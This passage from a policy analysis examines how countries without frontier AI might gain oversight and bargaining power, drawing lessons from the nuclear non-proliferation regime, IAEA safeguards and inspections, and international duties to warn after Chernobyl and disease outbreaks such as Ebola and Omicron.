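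The Quad (the United States, Australia, India and Japan) has had its own AI partnership since November 2026. All four countries also signed the San Francisco Declaration. The Quad's members choose their partners, so a country such as Kenya can't obtain the same ties by meeting a published standard.

Alignment doesn't reliably secure access to models either, as Britain's testers found in September. At their June summit in Évian, G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for non-American access to advanced American models, according to News Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). The talks came days after the order that cut off foreign users, which Macron called a "strictly nationalist" reaction. The scheme might make access more predictable for its members, but Washington would decide who counted as trusted unless they negotiated otherwise.

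### Who has something to bargain with

Australia, Singapore and the Emirates had all signed the Norwegian–Finnish call eight weeks before the San Francisco Declaration. The two texts are compatible, since one is mainly about how developers test their models and the other about who may obtain the technology. But a government that has promised to work with the United States to protect a supply chain will find it awkward to use that supply chain as a threat against it.

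| Asset | Some states that have it | Why it is hard to use |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-making equipment | Netherlands, Japan | The exporting company bears the loss; both states work closely with Washington |
| Minerals | Chile, Argentina, Kazakhstan | Other producers can fill the gap over time |
| Energy and capital | UAE, Qatar, Norway | Data centres still need chips designed in the United States |
| A large market | EU members together, India | Developers may delay products, and local users lose out |
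| Talent | Canada, France, United Kingdom | Researchers can move abroad |

Even strong assets are hard to pool, because one country would bear the cost of a benefit that many share. If the Netherlands refused to ship chip-making machines until every signatory of the call could test American models before release, Dutch workers and shareholders would lose money, while Kenya would gain as much from the testing as the Netherlands. The Dutch government might reasonably prefer a private deal that secured access for itself. A coalition could reduce this temptation by compensating the country that takes the risk, but neither call mentions compensation.

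Some states, such as Barbados, have a tiny market and no significant supply of machines or minerals to withhold. Their signatures still have some value to organisers who don't want their coalition to look exclusively rich and European. Small states could make their support conditional on something specific, such as two product tests a year by a member's institute. This would ask the signatories of the Norwegian–Finnish call only to start acting on a goal they already hold, which is for every region to have access to trusted evaluation.

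### Two kinds of membership under the five tests

Signing a call and joining Pax Silica affect a third country's capacity in quite different ways.

| Test | Signing the calls | Joining Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Published test results, if the repository opens; no right to a warning | Discussions on supply chains and security with the United States |
| Technical means | A promise of expertise and trusted evaluation | Possible investment in computing; no announced help with testing models |
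| Authority | Unchanged until national law changes | No new power over developers; pressure to restrict some exports |
| A say in the rules | Can join in shaping the proposals, which do not bind the United States or China | Can take part in deciding what to protect, in a partnership that Washington leads |
| Room to differ | Wide | Narrower in trade with countries that Washington distrusts |

The freedom in the first column is partly deliberate. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the Paris meeting that states could take different approaches to overseeing models, and the declaration refers to safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. This suits Japan, which has a safety institute and officials who can write such standards. Sierra Leone, the poorest country at the meeting, formally has the same freedom but would probably have to recognise others' standards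 until it had people to write its own.

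## Nuclear safeguards and supply controls

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared his proposed institution for overseeing frontier models to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states are not turning civilian nuclear material into weapons. The comparison is useful for third countries because nuclear policy also separates a few states that hold a dangerous technology from many that don't. States without nuclear weapons have gained checks on their neighbours, technical training and steady aid. In return, they accept inspections that the Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't require of states with weapons, and the governments that sell nuclear equipment have since added their own conditions.

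### The bargain in four articles

The Non-Proliferation Treaty dates from 1968 and took effect in 1970. Almost every state has joined, though India, Israel and Pakistan have not. Four of its eleven articles make up the bargain (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*).

Under Article II, a state without nuclear weapons promises not to make them, accept them from anyone or seek help in making them.

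Article III lets others check that promise. Each non-weapon state must accept IAEA safeguards (accounting and inspection) on all the uranium, plutonium and similar material in its peaceful nuclear activities. Weapon states have no such duty under the article, but every party is barred from supplying nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-weapon state unless safeguards cover the material. A non-weapon state that refuses inspections should therefore be unable to buy nuclear fuel from any party to the treaty.

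Article IV sets out what the non-weapon states get in return. It recognises an "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes without discrimination. Countries that are able to help others develop it must do so, with due consideration for the needs of developing areas. The article does not specify an amount of money or a particular technology.

Under Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, all parties promise to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament. The treaty provides no inspector to check whether they do.

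The deadlines in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty show that its drafters wanted to bind the states without nuclear weapons more tightly than those with them. The original non-weapon members had 180 days to start negotiating a safeguards agreement, which then had to enter into force within 18 months. The treaty asks only for "an early date" for talks on ending the arms race. In January 2025, almost 55 years after the treaty took effect, nine states had 12,241 warheads, about 90 percent of them American or Russian, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). That is far fewer than at the height of the Cold War, but New START, which limited the two largest arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

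Members can complain about this at review conferences, which take place every few years. The 2026 conference ended in May without an agreed text, the third in a row to do so, after the United States blocked agreement in 2015 and Russia objected to the text in 2022. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) describes a dispute over a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, which the United States insisted on and Iran rejected. Iran also objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. Negotiators had already removed a direct call for the United States and Russia to start talks on replacing New START.

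### The 1967 cut-off

The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states had done so by then, the last being China, little more than two years before the cutoff. India first tested a device in May 1974, according to CNN's *Nuclear Power/IAEA Fast Facts* (2026). It can therefore join the treaty only as a non-weapon state, which would mean giving up all its nuclear weapons.

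A cut-off date is unfair to latecomers, but it means that no state can gain the privileges of a weapon state by testing a bomb. A line based on capability would have rewarded states for testing one. Similarly, if an AI treaty gave special rights to any country that hosted a frontier developer, governments would have another reason to pay for one.

Changing the line is nearly impossible. An amendment needs a majority of all the parties, including every weapon state in the treaty and every party that sits on the IAEA's Board of Governors when the proposal circulates. A non-weapon state therefore has a veto only if it holds a Board seat at that time. Even a successful amendment binds only the states that ratify it.

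Non-weapon states lost bargaining power in May 1995, when the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely. The treaty had required a conference after 25 years to decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for fixed periods. Non-weapon states no longer have a date on which they could withhold renewal until the weapon states kept their commitments. Any state can still leave with three months' notice, as North Korea said it was doing in 2003, but leaving is a drastic step.

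### Declarations, accounts and visits

The standard safeguards agreement is meant only to detect the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material in time to act, and to deter diversion by making early detection likely.

A state begins by declaring what nuclear material it has and where. It also gives the IAEA the design of each plant, and inspectors check the building for pipes or rooms that the drawings omit. The operator then keeps a running inventory of the material.

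| Entry | Plutonium (kg) |
|---|---|
| In store on 1 January | 100 |
| Received during the year | 20 |
| Shipped out during the year | 30 |
| Should remain on 31 December | 90 |
| Inspectors find | 82 |
| Unaccounted for | 8 |

Some of the missing eight kilograms may have stuck to the inside of the equipment, or someone may have measured a shipment badly, so the difference doesn't prove that anyone stole or hid plutonium. But the state has to explain it, and the inspectors can look for evidence that supports or contradicts the explanation.

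Between inspectors' visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record who has been near it. In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, checked more than 24,000 seals, collected nearly 1,000 samples and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Samples can reveal what a state has left out of its accounts. In August 2003, for example, inspectors found traces of highly enriched uranium at an electrical plant in Iran.

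An account covers only the material and places that a state declares. A government that wanted a bomb could keep accurate records at one plant and build a second in secret. The Additional Protocol, a further agreement that a state can sign with the IAEA, addresses this weakness by giving inspectors more information and access to more places. They can enter a location within 24 hours of asking, and sometimes within two. In 2018 they made 183 such visits, out of 3,011 verifications, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*.

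The IAEA can draw a "broader conclusion" that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use once the state has signed both agreements and the agency has enough evidence. In a statement to the Board, EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, counted 75 states with that conclusion and another 63 that had signed both agreements but were still waiting for it. Evidence that a state has no secret plant takes years to build up.

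Inspectors also depend on the state to let them in. After the attacks of June 2025, Iran stopped sending accounting reports. That July, the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran by letter that it aims to detect the diversion of one bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month. The following March, the IAEA (2026) told its Board that Iran was admitting inspectors to undamaged sites but had still not provided all the reports and access its agreement required. Iran's neighbours therefore knew that the accounts were incomplete, but not whether anyone had moved the material.

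### Eight kilograms

The IAEA set a threshold for how much nuclear material is enough to worry about, since the treaty gives no figure. This "significant quantity" is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Uranium-235 is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. About 28 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent contains 25 kilograms of it, as does about 42 kilograms enriched to 60 percent.

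The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. It allows for losses during processing and manufacture, so it differs from a critical mass, the smallest amount that will sustain a chain reaction.

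States must still account for amounts smaller than a significant quantity. The significant quantity sets how large a diversion IAEA inspectors must be able to detect, which affects how precisely a plant has to measure its material and how many inspections it can expect. In the example above, the plant's missing plutonium is exactly one significant quantity.

The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, argued that the figures were far too high. In August 1994 it called on the IAEA to cut them to an eighth, or about 1 kilogram of plutonium and 3 of uranium-235. In a revised report the next year, NRDC called the existing values "outdated, technically erroneous, and even dangerous". Police had recently seized kilograms of stolen Russian material, and NRDC pointed to large accounting discrepancies at civilian plutonium plants.

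If NRDC was right, a state could divert enough plutonium for a weapon while its accounts still met the IAEA's target. But a lower threshold would have been hard to apply. A plant that processed 800 kilograms of plutonium a year and measured it to within one percent would have a margin of error of 8 kilograms, already a full significant quantity. To detect a loss of 1 kilogram, it would have to measure to within about an eighth of one percent, or accept cameras and inspectors at many more points. The country that owned the plant would bear much of that burden, even though its neighbours would get most of the reassurance.

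Most non-weapon states could not have settled the argument over how little plutonium a bomb needs. The best evidence comes from weapons programmes, which keep it secret, and Article II forbids non-weapon states to seek help with weapons work, so they had to accept the figure largely on trust. A country that adopts someone else's threshold for dangerous AI capabilities may have the same difficulty if the tests behind that threshold are classified.

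The figure at least applies equally to every non-weapon state. Eight kilograms of plutonium is as dangerous in Ghana as in Germany, but a loss of $100 million, the threshold in the hypothetical incident registry, is not equally serious in both. A physical quantity also leaves less room to argue about whether an event was serious.

### What non-weapon states received

Assurance is the benefit a small state would find hardest to obtain alone. A government worried about a neighbour's reactor would otherwise have to rely on its own spies or on what an ally chose to share. In 2024 the IAEA drew safeguards conclusions for 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards. Any government can use those conclusions, including one with no intelligence service or nuclear physicists. They aren't a guarantee, as Iran and North Korea show, but a missing conclusion or a refused visit is a warning.

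The IAEA also runs a technical cooperation programme, which puts Article IV into practice. Much of its work has little to do with power stations, such as radiotherapy for cancer, food safety and the management of water supplies. The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) puts expected funding for the programme at €129.1 million in 2026, or about 75 cents for every euro of the agency's €171.4 million regular budget for nuclear verification.

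Funding for verification is more secure than funding for cooperation. Verification is funded from the IAEA's regular budget. The main fund for cooperation depends on what members pledge and then pay, as the IAEA's *Technical Cooperation Report for 2024* (2025) shows.

| Technical Cooperation Fund, 2024 | Amount or number |
|---|---|
| Target | €96.0 million |
| Paid | €91.2 million (95.0 percent) |
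| Members that paid their share in full | 111 of 177 |
| Members that paid part | 16 |
| Members that paid nothing | 50 |
| Share of all payments from the United States and China | 41 percent |

The fund nearly reached its target even though more than a quarter of the members paid nothing, because a few large contributors supply most of the money. Ghana paid its full share of €22,080 and Barbados its €7,680. The members that paid nothing that year included both Malawi, whose share was €1,920, and New Zealand. Relying on large contributors is also a risk, since the fund would lose about a quarter of its money if the United States decided not to pay.

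Funding for the programme has been fairly reliable. Payments reached at least 92 percent of the target every year from 2015 to 2024. Total resources, including donations from outside the main fund, rose from €78.9 million to €135.4 million over that period, not adjusted for inflation, and added up to about €1.1 billion. The UN's proposed fund for AI capacity has a much larger target but no pledges yet. A ministry that wants to train testers and keep them may benefit more from a smaller sum that arrives every year.

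Inspection has probably also strengthened national regulators. A state can't report its nuclear material without an office that knows where the material is, and officials who learn to account for it can use the same skills to license a hospital's radiation equipment. The IAEA helps through its COMPASS training programme, which has completed its first regular cycle. It also sends advisory missions at a country's request, including some that review the country's rules and institutions for radiation safety and nuclear security. None of the AI mechanisms combines a duty to report with help in meeting it to the same extent.

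Non-weapon states also help run the agency. Its Board of Governors has 35 seats for 181 member states and meets five times a year. Eleven countries won seats for 2025–2027, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA wraps annual conference with key nuclear resolutions*. The Board can find that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, as it did with Iran, so a non-weapon state with a seat can help judge another country's conduct, which no third country can do through the US–China channel.

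### A lighter agreement that stopped being enough

The rules have also become stricter since states first accepted them. Many countries with little or no nuclear material have a small quantities protocol, which suspends much of the usual reporting and inspection. This spares poor countries work that would yield very little information. But the original version limited what inspectors could check, so the IAEA relied heavily on the state's own statements.

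In 2005 the Board revised the standard text and asked states with the original version to adopt the new one through an exchange of letters. Fifteen had still not done so in 2024. The IAEA (2025) states that, after so long, it can no longer draw a safeguards conclusion for such states.

The agency has a good reason for this, because a conclusion without evidence would make its other conclusions less credible. Still, the change shows how a committee can alter the terms for countries that aren't on it. Nobody has forced those states to sign the new text, and a state with no reactor may hardly notice the difference. But if it later wanted to import a research reactor, suppliers might expect the conclusion it lacked.

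An AI agency could face a similar choice if it let small states file a short yearly form and later found that the form missed most incidents. It might then ask for a longer form, which those states would accept more easily if the agency sent someone to help them complete it.

### Conditions from the suppliers

Article III's condition on exports applies to equipment "especially designed or prepared" for handling nuclear material, but the treaty doesn't list that equipment, so someone has to decide which pumps and valves count. This question became urgent in 1974, when India exploded a nuclear device after receiving foreign help for a civilian nuclear programme. Supplier governments responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which they agree on common conditions for exports.

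The Nuclear Suppliers Group has made it harder for a state to play sellers off against each other to obtain sensitive equipment. It has also moved some of the most important decisions out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A country that buys reactors but isn't a member has no vote on the group's conditions. It could meet every treaty obligation and still be unable to buy what it wanted, with no obvious place to appeal. Article III of the treaty requires safeguards to avoid hampering economic development, but a supplier can reply that it has merely chosen not to sell.

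In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group made an exception for India, allowing members to supply its civilian nuclear programme even though India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and was keeping its weapons. The United States, which wanted closer relations with India, had pressed for the change. Supporters could point out that the arrangement brought more of India's civilian reactors under IAEA inspection. But states that had renounced nuclear weapons in order to trade could fairly ask why India was allowed to trade and keep its weapons. A small country that had tested a bomb in 1974, as India had, would have been much less likely to get an exception.

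The United States also sets conditions through the agreements it signs with countries that want American nuclear technology. Its main concern is enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, because the same machines can produce fuel for a power station or material for a bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not forbid enrichment under safeguards, but the United Arab Emirates gave it up in its agreement with Washington, along with reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used fuel. South Korea refused to renounce enrichment permanently but accepted that it would need American consent.

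When the two countries negotiated, the Emirates had no nuclear industry to protect and wanted to reassure foreign partners, so it gave up a right it had little immediate use for. South Korea already had many reactors and was exporting the technology, so a permanent ban would have done it more harm. Both had the same right under the treaty, but their experience and industrial strength affected how much of it each kept.

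AI supply is developing in a similar way, through American export controls on chips and the Pax Silica partnership. A buyer that negotiates alone, as the Emirates did over enrichment, may accept a restriction that later becomes the starting point for talks with other buyers. Third countries could at least compare the terms they are offered before signing.

### Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

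In 1991 Argentina and Brazil founded a joint agency to account for and control their nuclear material. Both had been developing nuclear technology since the 1950s, and neither had yet joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Each country's inspectors check the other's plants. The IAEA accepted the joint agency as a partner but continued to do its own verification.

The treaty permits such arrangements, since states may conclude safeguards agreements "either individually or together with other States". Through the joint agency, each country gained its own inspectors, direct knowledge of its neighbour's plants and a role in verification that outsiders recognised, which was more than a vote on other people's rules would have given it. The IAEA could still check the results, so the two countries had not set themselves an easier standard.

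This would be difficult to copy for frontier models. Argentina and Brazil each had plants that the other wanted to see, whereas Kenya and Ghana have no frontier laboratories to open to each other. But their hospitals, banks and ministries do use AI. Kenyan testers could examine a triage tool in Accra while Ghanaian testers examined one in Nairobi, using the same questions and the same record of failures. If the British institute then repeated a sample of the tests, other governments would have a reason to trust the rest.

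The countries would have to start with products they control, because a foreign developer might refuse to show them its internal records. Even so, two or three such exchanges would produce experienced testers, and a regional body that could prove its results were sound would be better placed to ask for access later.

### What could an AI inspector count?

Støre's institution may be a long way off, since Kyle Chan of Brookings considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for now and the UN is proposing only a voluntary framework. Even if governments did agree to create an IAEA for AI, its inspectors would need something they could count.

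Plutonium accounting can detect theft because stolen material is missing from the store. Model weights are a computer file, so an employee can copy them to a server abroad while the original stays in place, and an inspector who checks the inventory will find nothing missing. A state that recovers stolen plutonium has largely solved the problem, but a company that recovers a stolen hard drive may have solved nothing, because the thief could already have made thousands of copies of the weights.

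Chips are a closer equivalent to nuclear material because they are physical objects, few companies can make the best ones, and training a frontier model takes a great many of them. An agency could register large data centres, seal equipment and search satellite images for undeclared sites. Some laws already set thresholds based on the amount of computing used to train a model. The United States and China have most of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, so agreements with those two governments alone would cover most of it.

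Counting the chips at a site shows how much computing it can do, but not what the chips have been used for. The same chips can train a model that reads X-rays or one that hacks into hospital computers. To tell the difference, inspectors would need records of what the chips had run and perhaps access to the model itself, both of which companies guard closely. Controlling chips also becomes less effective after training, because running a finished model takes far fewer of them.

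Private ownership of AI companies does not rule out international inspection. The nuclear treaty binds governments, but private companies own many of the reactors under safeguards. A power company in Japan admits IAEA inspectors because the Japanese state has agreed to let them in. The United States could place the same duty on OpenAI or Anthropic by law, and China could do so for its own developers.

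Who gets inspected is a much bigger problem for third countries. The treaty requires inspections in states without nuclear weapons but not in the weapon states. Under a close copy of it for AI, Kenya would be subject to inspection and the laboratories in California and Beijing would be exempt. Third countries mainly need inspections in the United States and China, because the models most likely to harm them come from there. They would be asking both countries to accept mandatory inspections, which no weapon state accepted in 1968.

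Third countries would also have less to offer in an AI agreement than some states had in the nuclear treaty. Some of the states that signed that treaty could have built weapons, so their promise not to gave them bargaining power. Few third countries could build a frontier model soon, and a promise not to try would give a country like Malawi no bargaining power with the United States. States with chip-making machines, energy or a large market would have something else to offer. Countries without such assets would need one of these states to bargain for them, or would have to accept an agency that tests released products but does not oversee the laboratories.

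A limited agency of that kind could still copy the most successful parts of the nuclear regime. It could publish a yearly conclusion on each widely used model and train officials in every member state, funded by agreed contributions from its members. It would need copies of the products, the right to publish its results and more money than the voluntary AI bodies have so far received, but it would not need to track model weights or inspect data centres.

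### The nuclear regime on the five tests

Ghana, for example, is an IAEA member without nuclear weapons. It is well informed about civilian nuclear material abroad because it can read safeguards conclusions on nearly every state. It learns much less about the weapon states' arsenals, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not open to inspection. The 1986 Chernobyl accident led to separate agreements on warning other countries of nuclear accidents.

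Ghana can keep accounts of its own nuclear material and ask for training and advisory missions. It relies on the International Atomic Energy Agency to inspect other countries, and has no practical way to check whether the agency's eight-kilogram figure for plutonium is right. Ghana is still better placed here than with frontier AI models, because no agency inspects their developers on its behalf.

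Ghana has full authority at home, so it can refuse to license a reactor even if the seller's government wants it approved. It cannot punish a neighbour that hides nuclear material, but if it held a Board seat, it could vote on whether that neighbour had broken its safeguards agreement.

A third country outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group has more say over some nuclear rules than others. As a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it can propose an amendment, and it could block one while it sits on the International Atomic Energy Agency's Board of Governors. It has no vote on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's conditions, and it would negotiate a cooperation agreement with the United States on its own.

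Ghana can't opt out of safeguards while it remains in the treaty, and leaving would endanger its access to nuclear trade. India, which never joined, obtained an exception that Ghana could hardly expect. The difficulty of leaving is the part of the nuclear bargain that third countries have most reason to avoid repeating in AI. They could insist on an expiry date in any AI agreement, so that states that accept inspection can refuse to renew it if the leading powers have not kept their promises.

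## Warning duties after Chernobyl and in disease outbreaks

Governments that want a duty to warn about AI incidents can study two existing duties. After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, states agreed to warn any country that radiation from an accident might reach. Under the International Health Regulations of 2005, they must report serious outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO). Both duties help countries with little technology of their own. However, a country that promptly reports an outbreak can lose travel and trade because other governments close their borders to it.

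### From Chernobyl to two conventions

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded at 1:23 a.m. on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government told no other country. On the morning of 28 April, a worker set off a radiation alarm at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear power station more than 1,000 kilometres away. The Swedes ruled out a leak of their own, used the wind to work out where the radiation had come from, and asked Moscow about it. Soviet officials at first denied knowing of any accident. Soviet television carried a short announcement that evening, about 68 hours after the explosion. Other governments could have used that time to prepare advice on milk, vegetables and outdoor work.

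Experts drafted two treaties over the summer, and the IAEA's members adopted both on 26 September, five months after the explosion. The first took effect on 27 October, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). The second, on assistance, followed in February 1987. Governments could move this fast partly because neither treaty required them to close or alter a reactor.

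### Who has to warn whom

The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) requires a state to give warning of an accident caused by its own facilities or activities, or by those of "persons or legal entities under its jurisdiction or control". A government therefore has to give warning even if a private company runs the reactor.

The treaty requires a government to give warning when radioactive material has escaped or is likely to escape, and the release has crossed or may cross a border in a way that could matter for another state's radiological safety. It sets no minimum dose or quantity. Because the duty covers releases that "may" cross a border, a government has to give warning before it knows that anyone abroad will be harmed.

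The state must then "forthwith" notify the IAEA and every state the release may physically affect. A country is entitled to this warning even if it has no reactor or nuclear expertise. The IAEA must pass the notice on to the treaty's parties, its own members and any other state that may be affected, so even a country that never joined the treaty should be warned. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* lists 136 parties, four of which are international organisations.

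The first message gives the nature, time and, where appropriate, exact location of the accident. The state must then promptly provide fuller information, including the cause, how the accident is likely to develop, what escaped and how much, the weather that will carry it, the results of monitoring and the protective measures taken. It must also send updates and, as far as is reasonably practicable, answer questions from the countries affected. Every party must name a contact point available at all hours.

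One article of the treaty helps countries that can't rely on a neighbour to warn them. A party with no nuclear activities can ask the IAEA to look into setting up a radiation monitoring system if it borders a state that has a nuclear programme but hasn't joined. Such monitoring had proved valuable in April 1986, when detectors in Sweden picked up radiation from Chernobyl.

The treaty has several weaknesses. The state that had the accident decides, at least initially, whether the release could matter abroad. It has to share only the data it has at the time, and it can supply some of that in confidence. The treaty sets no penalty for failing to report an accident, and states can opt out of arbitration and the International Court of Justice when they join. The duty to report also excludes accidents with nuclear weapons, although states may report them voluntarily. Governments would probably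 ask for a similar exemption for military AI.

The assistance treaty covers help after the warning. Any party can ask another party or the IAEA for help, wherever the accident began. A party that receives a request must promptly decide whether it can help and on what terms, but it can refuse. The country that asked for help directs the work on its own territory. When deciding whether to charge for their costs, helpers are supposed to consider the needs of developing countries and countries without nuclear facilities.

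### What happened at Fukushima

An earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan on 11 March 2011, and three of its reactors melted down over the following days. Japanese officials were in contact with the IAEA from the first day, so other countries did not have to discover the accident through their own radiation detectors. The IAEA later acknowledged that communication with Japan's official contact point was difficult at first. It improved after the agency's director general flew to Tokyo and stationed liaison officers there.

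Early notice of the Fukushima accident did not make the danger clear to other countries. Japan ordered people within 20 kilometres of the plant to leave, while the United States told its citizens to stay 80 kilometres away. The United States could assess the danger itself because it had reactor specialists. A Pacific island state with workers or students in Japan had to choose between two sets of advice without being able to check either.

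In April the plant's operator released about 11,500 tonnes of mildly radioactive water into the sea, and South Korea complained that it had received no warning. Japan maintained that it had broken no international law. The treaty leaves room for such disputes because it sets no numerical threshold for when a release matters to a neighbouring state.

After the accident, the IAEA's members expanded its role in emergencies to include assessing how an accident is likely to develop and sharing that assessment with other states. This helps countries without reactor specialists more than a faster first message would, because they can receive a message within minutes and still not know what to do.

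### Seven levels for the public

News reports often describe Fukushima and Chernobyl as level 7 accidents. The number comes from the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which the IAEA and the OECD's nuclear agency introduced in 1990 to tell the public how serious an event is. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. Each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States was a level 5.

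The legal duty to warn does not depend on an event's rating on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale. The country where the event happened usually assigns the rating and may have to revise it as it learns more. Japan first rated Fukushima at level 4, then raised it to 5 a week after the earthquake and to 7 a month after it. If the duty had applied only from level 5, Japan could lawfully have waited a week before warning other states.

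An event can also rank high on the scale without endangering another country. A 1999 accident at a fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan, was rated level 4 and fatally injured two workers, but very little radioactive material escaped. A government designing an AI mechanism could likewise separate ratings from warnings. It could grade incidents slowly and publicly for statistics, and use a simpler question to decide whom to warn immediately.

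### Four questions about an outbreak

Governments revised the International Health Regulations after SARS, a lung disease that China was slow to report and that spread from there to more than two dozen countries in 2002 and 2003. The revised rules bind 196 states. Each state has a national office that must assess urgent reports within 48 hours, using four questions listed by PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas. If the answer to any two is yes, the state must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment.

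Countries must give notice of any case of smallpox, SARS, wild polio or a new type of human influenza without first working through the questions in the official flowchart, a copy of which is on the website of Bahrain's Ministry of Health.

A 2026 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) shows how the questions apply. On 5 May, WHO received an alert about an unknown illness in Mongbwalu, a mining area in Ituri province (WHO, 2026).

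| Question | What the alert and the location showed | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the public health impact serious? | High mortality; four health workers had died within four days | Yes |
| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | Nobody knew what the illness was | Yes |
| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | Miners and traders move through the area; the province borders Uganda and South Sudan | Yes |
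| Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions? | Governments had imposed them in earlier deadly outbreaks | Probably |

The first two answers were enough to make the event notifiable ten days before a laboratory identified the virus. A definition that depends on a known cause would not have covered it until 15 May. By then, a man who had travelled from the DRC to Uganda had died in hospital there.

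WHO can act on reports from doctors or the press before a government formally notifies it. It can ask the government to confirm them, and a reply is normally due within 24 hours. In mid-May, WHO had already sent experts and supplies while it was still following up the official notification with the DRC and Uganda. None of the AI mechanisms has an office with the standing to ask a government or developer about an unconfirmed report and expect an answer within a day.

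### The capacity to notice

A country can't report an outbreak that its clinics haven't recognised. The first known patient in Ituri, a health worker, fell ill on 24 April. The provincial laboratory tested 20 samples with the standard Ebola test, and all came back negative because the outbreak involved Bundibugyo virus, a rarer relative of the virus that test detects. The national laboratory in Kinshasa identified it on 15 May. WHO describes a four-week detection gap between the first patient's symptoms and confirmation, but by its own dates the gap was about three weeks.

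The regulations therefore also require every state to build core capacities. Local clinics must be able to spot unusual illness and report what they know. The national government must be able to assess reports, confirm a diagnosis in a laboratory and send a team. Main airports and ports need their own plans. The original deadline was 2012, but by late 2014, after many states had received extensions, only 64 said they had built these capacities.

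Countries now score themselves every year. The worldwide average has recently been about 65 out of 100, and the average for WHO's African region about 50. A government might overstate its scores to look competent or understate them to attract aid. In 2016 WHO introduced voluntary evaluations in which foreign experts assess a country together with its own officials. More than 100 countries have hosted one, and the evaluators have generally given lower scores than the countries gave themselves.

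Even the outside scores are an imperfect guide. The United States scored well before the covid pandemic and then suffered one of the highest death tolls in the world. The evaluations can show that a country has laboratories and trained staff, but they are less reliable for predicting whether its leaders will listen to those staff.

The regulations ask states to help each other build these capacities "to the extent possible", but they came without a fund of their own, which largely explains the scores. The duty to report took effect for every state in 2007, but a poor country might still lack the laboratory it needed to comply.

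The Ituri outbreak also shows that a warning can do little by itself. WHO declared an international emergency within two days of confirmation, but by 17 November the DRC had 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). No licensed vaccine exists for this virus, and fighting in the east kept response teams from reaching some of the people they needed to.

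### Indonesia withholds its viruses

For decades, countries had shared influenza samples for free with a WHO network of laboratories. The laboratories tracked how the viruses were changing and prepared strains that companies used to make vaccines. In early 2007, Indonesia had more human deaths from H5N1 bird flu than any other country. It had stopped sending samples after learning that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian virus.

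Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, objected that her country supplied the virus but could not count on getting the vaccine. Rich countries had placed advance orders, and factories worldwide could make only enough for a small part of the world's population. Indonesia claimed sovereignty over viruses found on its territory and said it would share them only on different terms.

Critics replied that Indonesia was putting everyone at risk, including Indonesians. Without fresh samples, scientists could not easily tell whether the virus was beginning to spread between people or becoming resistant to drugs. Some also argued that Indonesia was violating the health regulations, which require states to share public health information but don't clearly say that this includes physical samples.

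WHO's members agreed in May 2007 to negotiate new terms. During the four years of talks, rich countries bought most of the early vaccine for the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which strengthened Indonesia's argument. In May 2011 the members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, in which countries agreed to share influenza viruses with pandemic potential. Companies that want the viruses sign contracts with WHO and choose from a list of commitments, such as donating at least a tenth of their pandemic vaccine production or reserving a tenth for sale at affordable prices. Companies that use the network also pay about half its running costs.

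The contracts bind the companies that sign them, even though the framework isn't a treaty. Poor countries thus gained a claim on foreign manufacturers without having to regulate them. The contracts haven't been tested in an emergency, since no influenza pandemic has occurred since 2011. A government whose own citizens were waiting for vaccine might stop a company from shipping it abroad.

### Omicron and the cost of reporting

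In November 2021 scientists in Botswana and South Africa identified a heavily mutated variant of the covid virus. South Africa reported it to WHO on 24 November and announced it publicly the next day. Within hours, Britain announced a ban on flights from six southern African countries. WHO named the variant Omicron on 26 November. The same day, the United States barred most travellers from eight countries in the region, some of which had reported no cases.

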